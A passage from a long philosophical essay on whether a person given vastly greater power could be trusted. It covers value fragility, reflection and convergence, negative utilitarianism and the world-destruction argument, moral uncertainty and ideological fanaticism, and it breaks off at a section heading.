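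Ngo later added a note that he no longer really thinks of this as an AI safety problem, but he did not withdraw his prediction about the billion-year brain. He had already suggested in 2019 that people might be able to leave the problem until civilisation was stable, and that advanced AI might help them reduce the drift.

An amplified person could avoid the drift from a billion years of thinking by making a few decisions in the first week and then stopping. They could also lock in their values in advance, but that would preserve any mistakes in those values. Someone who fears their future self therefore has to use their present values to decide whether that self is more likely to be corrupt or better informed.

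### Carlsmith's question about other people

A person's values might also be dangerous before they drift at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety as a field, has long argued that value is fragile, meaning that a future shaped by values very like ours, but missing one essential part, might be worth almost nothing. For example, beings who shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might spend eternity replaying one perfect experience.

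People usually support this claim with extremal Goodhart. A slightly wrong set of values may mostly agree with the right one about the options people have today, but a very powerful mind can choose among vastly more options, most of them unlike anything that has ever existed. If the agreement breaks down completely among these, then an option's being the best by the wrong values is no evidence of how good it really is. We should expect it to be about as good as an option chosen at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worthless. Writers on the subject call any such result "paperclips", after an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips.

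In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked why this argument should apply only to machines. The argument doesn't specify how small a difference in values must be to be harmless. Humans resemble each other in their genes, brains and upbringing far more than they resemble an AI, but nobody has shown that they are similar enough for their differences to be harmless. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a universe of endlessly repeated bliss, or with life in a machine that produces pleasant illusions. Yudkowsky seems to think that such a universe would have almost no value. If he is right, and if Carlsmith's friends would still want it on reflection, then from his point of view the universe they want is little better than one full of paperclips.

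The same could happen among people who seem to agree. Carlsmith imagines classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, splitting into factions over which state of mind is happiest. Each faction would consider the universe the others wanted a waste.

The blogger Scott Alexander compares moral theories to the train lines around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it doesn't matter which line you take, because they all go to the same places. After that, one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Moral theories similarly agree that it is good to give to charity and bad to steal from the poor, since people designed them to fit cases like these. Alexander suggests that a utilitarian who followed his theory much further would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious believer who did the same would spend all his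 time in giant cubes of semiprecious stone, singing songs of praise.

Carlsmith then applies the argument to a single person. Reading a book, falling in love or having indigestion might slightly change your values. If any slight difference is fatal, you can't trust even the person you will be tomorrow with power. Carlsmith doesn't believe this, and he thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. But he thinks people who believe value is fragile, and who also expect someone or something to optimise the whole future very hard, need to explain where the argument stops. They could answer that people's values would converge on reflection, which Carlsmith calls a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

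### Replies

Katja Grace, who also studies the risks of AI, has pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples of slightly different values are unusual because they leave out a value entirely. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, she observes that one could also call human faces fragile, because a face with no nose hardly looks like a face. But programs that learn to produce pictures of faces almost never leave out the nose. Decent people likewise tend to have much the same concerns and weigh them differently, and few have no capacity for boredom or pity.

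This is a good reply to the examples but a weaker one to extremal Goodhart, because a program that produces typical faces isn't searching for an extreme one. If someone searches for the image that a program scores highest as a face, the result can be unrecognisable.

A person's values can also include wanting other people to get what they want. A grandmother who wants this for her grandchildren may not know what they want, but if she became all-powerful she could find out and provide it. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that this is the main reason to be hopeful about powerful humans, because two people's wishes can't differ much when one person wants the other's to be fulfilled. He thought at least some people would keep this concern for others on reflection, so one would have to pick the right person. This concern is probably the best reason to think someone could safely be given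 vastly greater power. The argument also applies to the people Zhu's critic had in mind, who would let the world go on deliberating. They don't have to share anyone else's idea of a good future as long as they want other people to have a say in it.

Another commenter imagined a world in which everybody wants lots of tasty food and nobody cares if others starve. Any of these people would be a disastrous dictator, but they could all agree to build a machine that feeds everyone. The example is encouraging for cases where people have to agree, but less so for Zhu's button, because whoever it amplifies no longer needs anyone's agreement.

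A third commenter doubted that people would follow their theories so far. He thought someone whose theory required rats on heroin might change the theory instead, because people often use moral theories to justify what they are already inclined to do. He guessed that people who disagree in surveys about endangering one life to save ten would act more alike if it were their job to decide. He had no data, but if he is right, people differ less than their philosophies suggest, and the most dangerous are those who take their philosophies seriously.

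The pessimists had no better evidence. One said he valued giving part of the future to an average human about as much as giving it to a paperclip maximiser, and cited a newspaper story about a British lottery winner who had spent £9.7 million on cocaine and parties. Others replied that lottery winners in tabloids are not typical, and that this one had given his mother, aunt and sister £1 million each.

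Another objection was that the argument proves too much. If adding powerful strangers with different values to the world is dangerous, then ordinary population growth should be dangerous too, yet few of us would prefer a world of 800 million people to one of 8 billion just to have a larger share of the power. The reply was that ordinary strangers trade with us, mostly care about us a little, and don't have the power to reshape the galaxy. Someone whose values differ from ours could be an excellent neighbour but, from our point of view, a terrible dictator.

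That reply seems right, and it fits Carlsmith's own conclusion. He thinks much of the trouble comes from imagining anyone at all as a dictator who optimises the universe as hard as possible. People have never had identical values, and they have lived together partly by preventing anyone from gaining total power. He therefore suggests treating AI alignment partly as a balance-of-power problem. But he warns that dividing power is not enough, because many rulers may be no better for you than one if none of them cares what happens to you.

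### A toy case

A simple calculation shows when a difference in values is fatal. Suppose only two goods matter, say pleasure and knowledge, and an amplified person divides a budget *B* between them, spending *x* on pleasure and *y* on knowledge, so that *x* + *y* = *B*. If he wants only pleasure, he chooses *x* = *B* and *y* = 0.

First, let the true value of the outcome be √*x* + √*y*, which means that each extra unit of a good adds a little less than the one before. The best choice is an even split, which gives 2√(*B*/2), or √(2*B*). The amplified person achieves only √*B*. The share of the best outcome that survives is

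√*B* / √(2*B*) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, or about 71%.

The budget cancels out, so the answer is 71% whether he controls a household or a galaxy.

Now let the true value be the smaller of *x* and *y*. The two goods are like left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are useless without matching right ones. An even split gives *B*/2, but the amplified person has no knowledge to go with his pleasure, so he achieves a value of zero, again at any scale.

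Somebody who undervalues knowledge but doesn't ignore it does better. For example, someone who maximises √*x* + ⅓√*y* will spend 10% of the budget on knowledge.

| How the two goods combine | Share of the best value if he spends nothing on knowledge | Share if he spends 10% on it |
|---|---|---|
| Add the amounts | 100% | 100% |
| Add the square roots | 71% | 89% |
| Multiply the amounts | 0% | 36% |
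| Take the smaller amount | 0% | 20% |

Whether value is fragile depends on how goods combine. If goods can replace each other, even a large difference in values may do little harm. If each is useless without the others, ignoring one destroys all the value, and undervaluing one destroys much of it. The two columns correspond roughly to Grace's distinction between a face with no nose and a face with a small one.

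The number of goods also matters. If there are 100 goods and true value is the sum of the square roots of their amounts, a fanatic who wants only one good achieves 1/√100, or 10%, of the best outcome. A person who cares equally about 99 of them and overlooks the last achieves more than 99%. If true value is instead the smallest of the 100 amounts, both achieve nothing of value.

Scale makes no difference to these percentages, but it does matter once there are other people in the example. Suppose that true value is the smaller of the amounts of pleasure and knowledge, and that other people already supply 50 units of pleasure and 100 of knowledge. The man has 10 units of his own and spends them all on pleasure, which raises the true value from 50 to 60, so his values look excellent to everyone. Then he gains control of all 160 units and spends them on pleasure too, and the true value falls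 to zero. The best use of them, an even split, would have produced 80. His values were the same throughout, but at first other people supplied the knowledge he didn't care about.

Nobody knows which formula is closest to the truth, and it probably varies from good to good. Consciousness seems essential, because pleasure and friendship seem to need somebody to experience them. Chess does not, since a future without it would be only slightly worse. If so, it matters more that an amplified person has every essential concern than that they agree with us about everything. The formulas also leave out harmful values. A ruler who wants his enemies to suffer forever could produce a world much worse than an empty one.

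### Whether reflection would bring people together

Differences in present values would matter less if people came to agree after learning more and thinking longer. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Anyone who wants to help Fred should give him box B.

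In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing so because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, although he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes one day to stop hating anyone. If he hated Steve less, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of what Fred really wants.

Yudkowsky describes three problems with working out what people would want. Spread is unpredictability, as when Fred might end up wanting any of several things. Muddle is inconsistency, as when he would complain if he got a banana and also if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is today. All three are reasons not to act on the result, and they are stronger reasons against doing something positive than against preventing a loss. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value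 cheesecake enormously, for no reason we could understand. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have.

The proposal does not require everyone to agree. A strong and consistent preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one among 60%. If people's wishes are too chaotic, Yudkowsky wants the AI to stop visibly instead of guessing. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* similarly limits the AI to acting where most people would predictably want the same things. For example, nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips, but agree on little else.

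A single amplified person lacks most of these protections. Their wishes aren't compared with anyone else's, and nothing shuts them down if those wishes become chaotic. Yudkowsky also thought it a mistake to work out what someone would become if they decided everything alone in a padded cell, because other people help make us nicer. Zhu's amplified person may be similarly isolated, though in great comfort. They could still adopt some of Yudkowsky's caution, for example by readily preventing disasters but imposing improvements only when nearly everyone would want them.

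Yudkowsky's readers disagree about how much he expected people's values to agree. He has warned against treating human opponents as though they merely had different goals and there was nothing to argue about. He thinks even a psychopath shares a moral outlook with the rest of us if, fully informed, he would take a pill to stop being one, though some psychopaths might refuse. One of Carlsmith's commenters did not expect a psychopath to end up wanting paperclips, but also did not expect to be happy, or even necessarily to exist, in the psychopath's ideal world. People's values after reflection could be close together compared with all possible goals and still differ enough to be worrying.

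There may be no definite answer to what even one person would want on reflection. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) discussed the popular view that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. This had been something like his own best guess, but he came to doubt that it could provide the authoritative standard people hoped for. He named circularity, indeterminacy and passivity as its main problems.

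The circularity arises because somebody has to decide which version of you counts as ideal, and that decision already depends on values. Indeterminacy is a problem because there are many ways to learn more and think longer, and they may lead to different conclusions. Suppose one version of a woman spends a thousand years in a monastery and another spends them in a parliament. If they disagree about whether solitude is a good life, it is hard to see what would make either one the true judge of her values. The worry about passivity is that a person might keep trying to find out what their ideal self would choose when the choice is theirs to make. Carlsmith concludes that people have to "actively create" themselves, often here and now. He is happy to consult an imaginary ghost of himself that has unlimited patience and can go anywhere in space and time, but he still has to make the decision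 himself.

One reader suggested that the view might serve as a stand-in until somebody works out what morality is. We don't define mathematical truth as whatever an ideal mathematician would believe, but we might have when we understood mathematics less well. If there are moral facts as there are mathematical ones, reflection has something to converge on. Otherwise, two wise and decent people could reflect for a million years and end up far apart without either having made a mistake.

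### Whether most people would reflect at all

Dai raised a more down-to-earth doubt in 2021. He thought many AI researchers assumed that people know they are confused about morality and are eager to work out what they really value, but he believed this was true of few people besides moral philosophers and the researchers themselves. To explain everyone else, he relied on the writer Will Storr, who describes morality as a game in which people win status by displaying virtue. Storr's evidence includes a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, of which only 31 were anonymous. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since people often give a kidney to a relative. Storr's historical examples are better. One is Marie Stopes, a birth control campaigner whom readers of *The Guardian* voted Woman of the Millennium. She was also an antisemite who wanted to stop people she considered unfit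 from having children.

If Storr is right, an amplified person might see no reason to question a morality that had always won them approval. They might also lose interest in that morality once they no longer needed anyone's approval.

One commenter objected that philosophers also compete for status, in a group that happens to award it for careful reasoning. She thought people's real values were largely genetic and didn't change much, while the values they claimed to have varied. She also thought an AI could limit how badly things could go by giving each person a private world to their own taste. Dai worried that people would fill their private worlds with simulated enemies to punish or low-status people to dominate. The commenter agreed that some of this could happen, but still much preferred it to an AI turning everything into paperclips.

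Dai also had a more arithmetical objection. He guessed that the private worlds might be midway between paperclips and the best possible future on a logarithmic scale. Suppose, for illustration, that paperclips are worth 1 and the best possible future is worth 10<sup>40</sup>. The midpoint is then 10<sup>20</sup>, which is a hundred billion billion times better than paperclips but only one part in 10<sup>20</sup> of what was possible. Most people would consider that outcome a paradise, but somebody who wants as much value as possible would find it almost as disappointing as paperclips.

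In 2025 William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, philosophers at the research organisation Forethought, argued in a series of essays that only a narrow range of possible futures is nearly ideal. They suggested that the value of the future may behave like the product of many separate factors, so doing badly on just one would lose most of that value. The factors might include how people treat digital minds and what they do with the resources of space. A society that achieves 90% on each of ten such factors would get only 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, of the best possible value. If this is right, many pleasant futures, such as the retired schoolteacher's comfortable world, would count as catastrophes in Zhu's sense.

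MacAskill and Moorhouse did not expect everyone to converge on the right values and put more hope in bargains between people who want different things. Someone who cares mostly about distant galaxies could leave the Earth to people who care mostly about the Earth, and each side would get nearly everything it wanted. An amplified person could offer the same bargain, but nobody could insist on it.

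## Negative utilitarianism and other value systems under great power

A bargain over the future works only with people who want there to be a future. Zhu thought that a naive negative utilitarian who became a quadrillion times more powerful might kill everyone, presumably because dead people don't suffer. He didn't explain which negative utilitarians he meant to exclude by "naive".

The word might exclude people who haven't thought about the practical difficulties. Somebody who hopes to end all suffering by starting a nuclear war is naive, because the war would probably leave many survivors in misery. A better-informed person with the same values would not start the war, but would use a more reliable method if one became available. The word might instead exclude people who are certain that their theory is right, or who think nothing matters except suffering. Someone who has doubts, or who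 also thinks killing is wrong, may be much safer than someone who only understands the practical difficulties.

### Four forms of the view

Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), distinguishes four forms of the theory:

- Strong (Ord calls it absolute): only suffering counts.
- Lexical: happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh any amount of suffering.
- Threshold: there is some amount of suffering that no amount of happiness can outweigh.
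- Weak: happiness can always outweigh suffering, but suffering counts for more.

Under all four value systems, the right act is the one with the best outcome. The same is true under classical utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight.

Suppose the future will contain 1,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, and someone can prevent both by killing everyone painlessly. Under the strong and lexical forms of negative utilitarianism, they should do so. Under the threshold form, they should do so only if the suffering includes something that happiness can't outweigh. One person's torture might qualify, while many headaches might not. Under a weak form that counts suffering ten times as heavily as happiness, the future is worth 1,000 − 10 × 10 = 900 units, so they shouldn't kill anyone. Killing everyone would be better only if suffering counted more than 100 times as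 heavily. Negative utilitarians therefore range from people who would end the world to prevent one headache to people who would seldom disagree with a classical utilitarian.

### The world-destruction argument

The modern debate began with Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper held that there is "no symmetry between suffering and happiness", because someone in pain makes a direct appeal for help and there is no similar appeal to make a person happier who is already doing well. He proposed that we aim for the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness of the greatest number.

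R. N. Smart replied in the journal *Mind* in 1958. He gave the view its name and introduced the benevolent world-exploder, who destroys humanity to spare it further suffering. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, found an earlier version in Swedish. Ingemar Hedenius raised the problem in 1955 against his own theory, on which some evils are so bad that no good can make up for them. The argument goes roughly as follows:

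1. According to strong negative utilitarianism, the right act is whichever available act leads to the least suffering.
2. If people and animals go on living, some of them will suffer.
3. Somebody is able to kill them all painlessly, and nothing else this person could do would lead to as little suffering.
4. Strong negative utilitarianism therefore implies that this person ought to kill everyone.
5. But killing everyone would be wrong.
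6. So strong negative utilitarianism is false.

The third premise is false of everyone alive today, but it might become true of someone given vastly greater power. That is why the argument, which used to be about a theory, is now about whom to trust with that power.

According to Ord, Popper replied that the conclusion would follow if minimising suffering were the test of right action, but that he had meant it only as one of three rules of thumb for public policy, along with tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. Magnus Vinding disputes this reading in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (2022). He points out that Popper called these the most important principles of humanitarian ethics and thought all moral urgency came from suffering. Ord and Vinding agree that Popper was not a negative utilitarian. A ruler who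 followed all three principles would be far less dangerous than one who followed only the first, since destroying a planet of tolerant people against their will would clearly violate the principle of tolerance.

### Killing everyone and replacing them

Most philosophers who use the argument against negative utilitarianism prefer another form of consequentialism, often classical utilitarianism. Knutsson replies that classical utilitarianism has the same problem. If somebody could kill us all and replace us with happier beings, such as genetically modified people or sentient machines, total well-being would rise, so classical utilitarianism would require it. Dale Jamieson wrote in 1984 that many philosophers had rejected classical utilitarianism partly for this reason. Knutsson finds that hardly anyone has mentioned this objection in the academic literature since, while the one against negative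 utilitarianism keeps reappearing.

The table adapts Knutsson's cases. In each one the killing is painless, and the only alternative is to leave things alone.

| What somebody could do | Strong negative utilitarianism | Classical utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| End a world with more happiness than suffering ahead of it | Required | Forbidden |
| End a paradise where people have occasional mild headaches | Required | Forbidden |
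| End a world with more suffering than happiness ahead of it | Required | Required |
| Replace everyone with beings who suffer more but whose extra happiness is greater still | Forbidden | Required |
| Replace everyone in a perfect paradise with slightly happier beings who never suffer | Permitted | Required |

Knutsson thinks the classical cases are worse, because killing to prevent harm is generally less objectionable than killing to create benefits. His examples include putting down an injured animal and shooting somebody who is about to commit murder. He seems right about these examples, but killing everyone is importantly different. The animal has little to look forward to and the would-be murderer is a threat, whereas most of the world-exploder's victims would be neither dying nor dangerous, and would not want to be killed.

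The parallel is a good reply to someone who rejects negative utilitarianism for classical utilitarianism because of the killing. The Center for Reducing Suffering notes that Gustafsson, whose *Against Negative Utilitarianism* criticizes the theory, grants that many of the usual objections to it have counterparts against classical utilitarianism. But for anyone deciding whom to give more power, the parallel shows that a strict classical utilitarian may also be dangerous, without making a strict negative utilitarian any safer.

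### Accepting the conclusion

A negative utilitarian can also deny the fifth premise and say that painless extinction would not be so terrible. Knutsson argues that life on Earth goes very badly when everybody is counted, including animals. He cites two experts who rated the welfare of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave beef cattle 6 and 2, chickens raised for meat 3 and −8, and caged hens −8 and −7. He says these ratings are judgement calls, and the experts differ by 11 points on chickens raised for meat. But hens and chickens greatly outnumber cattle, and most wild animals die young.

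He also doubts that there is anything good to lose. He says he has never had an experience he would call better than neutral, and that at moments of great success he mostly felt relief. When others report better-than-neutral experiences, he doesn't insist that they are mistaken. He thinks they may be using different labels, and he isn't sure what more anyone could say.

This is an honest position, but a poor basis for killing eight billion people. Someone who acted on it would be treating a report about his own mind as decisive for everyone, including people who are fairly sure they have enjoyed things. Accepting that the killing would be right also gives no protection if the person who accepts it gains vastly greater power, because it answers an objection to the theory by dropping the objection to the killing.

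### Ord's criticisms and the answers to them

Whether thoughtful people will keep holding these views depends partly on objections unrelated to killing, and Ord raises one against each form.

Ord argues against the strong form by imagining a utopia full of love and joy, with no suffering, whose people are about to lose nearly everything they enjoy. They will be left with muzak and potatoes, but they won't suffer. A strong negative utilitarian is indifferent to this loss, which Ord finds callous. Vinding answers that Ord has made the duller world look bad by describing it as a loss, and he cites Bostrom and Ord's own work on status quo bias. If we had to create one of the two worlds from nothing, he doubts it would be wrong to choose the one whose people are perfectly untroubled and don't miss the joy. This removes some of the force of Ord's example, but many people would still rather create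 the utopia, and an amplified person would be acting on a world that already exists.

Ord argues against the lexical form with the example of someone in the utopia who pricks her thumb on a rose thorn and thinks the smell of the rose was worth it. The lexical view implies that it would be right to reduce everyone's life to muzak and potatoes to prevent the prick. Vinding replies that the moment of pain has a victim, and that it is not obvious how pleasure at another moment makes up for it. Accepting this reply means treating the woman's different moments rather like different people, and overruling her judgment that the smell was worth the pain.

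Ord's argument against the threshold form is more technical. Imagine a long series of pains, from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely milder than the one before. Suppose each is at most ten times as bad as the next. With 100 steps, agony is at most 10<sup>100</sup> times as bad as a pinprick, which is huge but finite. If some amount of happiness can outweigh a pinprick, and there is no limit to how much good more happiness can do, then enough happiness can outweigh agony. To avoid this conclusion, Ord argues, the threshold view needs a strange jump somewhere, such as a barely noticeable increase in pain that makes things infinitely worse.

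Vinding answers that this assumes we can measure badness with ordinary numbers and add it up. Someone can think that agony is worse than any number of pinpricks without thinking it is "infinitely" worse. That is correct, but much of the puzzle remains. Suppose we rank pains from agony down to pinpricks, and that for any number of people in one kind of pain, some larger number in the next milder kind would be at least as bad. Then some number of pinpricks is at least as bad as one person's agony. A defender of the threshold has to say where this reasoning fails, or that it fails somewhere but at no precise point. The second answer is defensible, since there is also no precise number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. But it would be harder for a ruler to rely on when deciding whether a particular world had crossed the threshold.

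Ord says the weak form is incoherent because there is no common unit in which suffering could count for more than happiness. If the unit is moral importance, a unit of each matters equally by definition. If the unit is contribution to a person's well-being, the theory opposes things that are good for everyone. Suppose everybody wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness. If suffering counts ten times as much, the total is 10 − 50 = −40, so the trade is wrong under the theory. Vinding proposes felt intensity as the unit, so that intense suffering can damage a life more than equally intense pleasure improves it. This seems a good answer to the charge of incoherence, though nobody knows how to compare the two intensities, and classical utilitarians have the same difficulty.

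Vinding adds that a weak negative utilitarian wouldn't in practice stop people from making such trades, because that kind of totalitarian interference would have terrible consequences. But an amplified ruler might avoid those consequences by quietly changing what people wanted, so that nobody resented the interference or even noticed it.

Ord's last objection is that many negative utilitarians must think it would be good, other things being equal, if one's mother died. Vinding replies that other things are seldom equal, since people prevent a great deal of suffering in others. He adds that classical utilitarianism allows torturing one's mother indefinitely if this creates enough bliss elsewhere. Knutsson (2016) had already complained that Ord made strong claims without mentioning published work that challenges them. For example, Ord wrote that, as far as he knew, no mainstream philosopher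 had ever supported negative utilitarianism, but Knutsson named several who have held it or something close to it.

### Replies that weaken as power grows

Many negative utilitarians say they would never try to destroy the world because the attempt would backfire. They need other people's cooperation to reduce suffering, and people would not cooperate with someone who wanted to commit mass murder. The attempt would also probably fail. Knutsson notes that a nuclear war would apparently not kill everyone, and that killing everyone with engineered germs would be extremely difficult.

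A successful attempt might not reduce suffering either. If only humans died, more wild animals would live and suffer in the space we left, with nobody to help them. If all animals died, creatures that can suffer might evolve again. Our descendants might also have reduced suffering elsewhere in the universe, or might equally have spread it. Knutsson lists these considerations without claiming to know whether suffering would fall overall.

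These reasons are good ones for somebody with a laboratory and a few followers, but much weaker for someone who can easily overpower the rest of the world. He needs no allies and won't get caught. He can sterilise the planet, guard it in case life returns, and search for suffering around other stars by himself. If humans were safe only because they might one day help wild animals, they are no longer safe once he can help those animals better himself.

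The same goes for the suggestion that a good utilitarian wouldn't think in utilitarian terms. On this account, we produce better results by developing a decent character and following ordinary moral rules, so the negative utilitarian should become someone who couldn't bring himself to kill. Knutsson isn't satisfied with this, partly because the best character depends on one's position. A nurse may do the most good by never considering murder, but a dictator who could save vast numbers from suffering might do the most good by being prepared to consider it, and this exception would apply most clearly to an amplified person.

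One of Knutsson's replies depends less on the amplified person being weak. The universe is probably very large and may contain many people who reason as he does. If he chooses to kill everyone, he should become a little more confident that they will do things he would hate. Even a small change in the odds could matter if enough of them face decisions as big as his. This reasoning applies even if he controls the Earth, but it relies on a disputed decision theory that lets him count what his choice reveals about distant strangers as well as what it causes.

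Power also creates a new alternative, because someone who could redesign every nervous system on Earth might abolish suffering and leave everybody alive. The third premise would then be false again. A weak or threshold negative utilitarian would probably welcome this. A strict follower of the strong form would still compare the risks. He would kill everyone if he thought suffering had a one in a million chance of returning while they lived and a smaller chance of returning after they were dead.

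### Rights and commitments

Vinding points out that someone can believe suffering matters more than happiness and also believe it is wrong to destroy the world. The first belief is about what is good and bad, and a person can combine it with rules about what nobody may do. A rule against killing people who want to live applies whether or not the killing would succeed, so extra power doesn't weaken the rule for someone who accepts it.

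*Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) revises negative utilitarianism to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. Instead of suffering alone, it counts the frustration of two needs, the need not to suffer and the need not to have one's autonomy dwarfed. When helping some people would frustrate the needs of others, Häyry sets the case aside for a fuller ethical analysis. This would make an amplified person stop and think before killing anybody, which is very valuable, but the same person would also be doing the analysis.

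Other versions of negative utilitarianism count frustrated preferences. Vinding says that on these views even a painless death is bad for a person who wants to live. A ruler who only adds up frustrated preferences could still conclude that he should kill everyone now. That would frustrate eight billion wishes to go on living, but if humanity survives, many times that number of people will be born, want to go on living, and eventually die anyway. He could not reach this conclusion if he thought people were entitled to refuse.

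A personal commitment could have a similar effect. Someone might promise before amplification never to kill because of a theory. Nobody could hold him to it afterward, and Glaucon would expect him to break it. But if he keeps the promise because he made it, and not because he fears the consequences, he has the same reason to keep it after amplification as before.

### Acting under moral uncertainty

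Suppose the amplified person isn't sure whether the negative or the classical view is right. He thinks ending the world would gain 1 unit of moral value if the negative view is true and lose 2 if the classical view is. His credence, or degree of confidence, in the negative view is *p*. The expected value of ending the world is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 2 = 3*p* − 2.

This is positive only if *p* is greater than 2/3. At 60% confidence in the negative view, he will therefore leave the world alone if he maximises expected moral value, but end it if he acts on whichever view seems more likely.

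The answer depends mostly on the figures of 1 and 2, and it is hard to say where they could come from. Comparing them means assuming that a unit on one theory is worth as much as a unit on the other. No third theory supplies a common scale, and changing the scale changes the answer.

| Loss on the classical view for each unit gained on the negative view | Confidence in the negative view above which he acts |
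|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 100 | 99% |

Uncertainty can therefore be dangerous too. On the top row, a person who is 90% confident in classical utilitarianism ends the world because of the other 10%. Lexical views, which hold that happiness can never outweigh suffering, make this worse. If someone represents that claim as an infinite gain from ending the world, any confidence at all in such a view decides the matter, unless they also give some credence to a view on which the loss is infinite.

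A cheap option to wait makes a larger difference than most changes of scale. Suppose he can study the question for a year and will certainly find out which view is right. On the negative view the delay costs 0.01 units, because people suffer in the meantime. Waiting is then worth 0.99*p*, since he ends the world a year late if the negative view is true and spares it otherwise. Ending the world at once beats this only if

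3*p* − 2 > 0.99*p*, or *p* > 2/2.01 ≈ 99.5%.

Even if the year's study has only a one in ten chance of settling the question, he should wait unless he is more than about 95% confident, because he can still end the world later but can't undo ending it.

A negative utilitarian who thinks a quadrillion times faster than we do loses almost nothing by waiting, because he can finish the year's study in far less than a second. This is one of the few ways amplification makes him safer. But the delay helps only if he expects to learn something. If he began with no doubts, he has no reason to wait, and if he is sliding into an epistemic pit, he may use the extra time to become surer of his mistake.

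### Other value systems with the same power

Classical utilitarianism is dangerous because it treats everyone as replaceable. A strict follower could kill everyone on Earth to make room for happier beings. But if he controlled a galaxy, he would gain very little by doing so, because one planet is a tiny part of it. If he had even slight doubts about killing, he might well leave us alone and fill other planets with happy beings. A strong negative utilitarian with the same power would have less reason to spare us, because Earth may contain most of the suffering he wants to end.

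Ethics with side constraints limits what a person may do, even to achieve a better result. A firm rule against killing would directly prevent the catastrophe in the world-destruction argument. But the constraints have to be the right ones. Knutsson describes a theory that combines maximising well-being and beauty with a duty to be courageous, and notes that someone could fulfil that duty while replacing the world with a more beautiful one. A rule against killing also doesn't prevent a bloodless tyranny. And an amplified person who refused any action with the slightest risk of killing someone could hardly do anything, so he would have to decide, for billions of people at once, how much risk the rule allows.

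Retributive creeds could lead to something worse than extinction, because their followers may want certain people to suffer. *David Althaus's Shortform* warns that fanatics may think it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers, and may count everyone outside their ideology as a wrongdoer. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al., 2026) reports a survey of 1,084 people in six countries. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% of respondents agreed that we should create hell if it doesn't exist, chose "forever" when asked how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity (about 80 million people) deserves this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% gave all three answers. Agreeing with a survey statement is much easier than acting on it, and some respondents may only have been expressing how much they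 hate murderers. But vastly greater power would make it possible for a person to act on opinions like these.

Althaus and colleagues describe ideological fanaticism as combining absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means necessary. They consider it a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and attribute 174 million deaths to fanatical actors, or 69% of all deaths from mass violence in their data. Totalitarian regimes, most of them also fanatical, account for 60% of these deaths from mass violence, and democracies for less than 3%. They also estimate very roughly, mostly from surveys about support for violence, that 6–12% of people alive today are fanatics.

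*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* makes its own classifications, and readers challenged them in the comments. An Indonesian sociologist pointed out that Western powers had encouraged the killing of between 500,000 and a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66 while presenting liberal democracy as a universal good. A co-author replied that the cause was fanatical anti-communism, and that liberal democracies had violated their own principles. Another commenter thought communists could say the same about Stalin. This reasoning risks circularity, because researchers who call any ideology fanatical once its followers commit a massacre will find that fanatics commit nearly all massacres. The co-author's better reply was that liberal democracies have courts, elections and a free press, which sometimes expose and correct their crimes. But a liberal given vastly greater power would be subject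 to these checks only for as long as he chose to keep them.

The three-part description also doesn't fit the world-exploder very well. A strict negative utilitarian could kill everyone out of pity, whereas Althaus and colleagues think there is no motive for mass harm without hatred of an enemy. Certainty seems a more important warning sign than hatred when deciding whom to give much greater power, because someone who is certain sees no reason to account for moral uncertainty or to wait. Althaus and colleagues remark that a Nazi who reasoned in probabilities would at least be open to changing his mind.

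An authoritarian creed is dangerous because it holds that one person or party has the right to rule and that opposition is illegitimate. That belief is enough to produce permanent tyranny, even if the creed involves no hatred or punishment, the ruler is mild, and everyone has enough to eat. A term limit would help only if the ruler felt bound by it.

Proselytising religion becomes dangerous when its followers think that other people's salvation justifies force, as the religious leader in Zhu's example might. Althaus and colleagues estimate from surveys that around 350 million Muslims support the death penalty for leaving Islam, and roughly 100 million African Christians think violence against civilians in defence of Christianity can be justified. They also say that the vast majority of Muslims are peaceful. Many believers already hold a doctrine that would prevent catastrophe, which is that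 faith is worthless unless a person accepts it freely. Someone who sincerely believed this would have a religious reason to leave unbelievers alone, however much power he had.

Deliberate pluralism is the view that people with different values should go on living by them and share control of the future. It protects against the ruler's own mistakes, since other people can still notice them and try to correct them. But it may also protect monstrous people. Althaus and colleagues warn that fanatics who permanently controlled even 1% of the accessible universe could cause suffering on an astronomical scale. A pluralist therefore has to decide whom not to tolerate, and Popper's rule about tolerating the tolerant is a reasonable start. The limits have to be strict enough to prevent private hells while still leaving room for people whose values differ widely from the ruler's.

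### What a theory implies and what its followers would do

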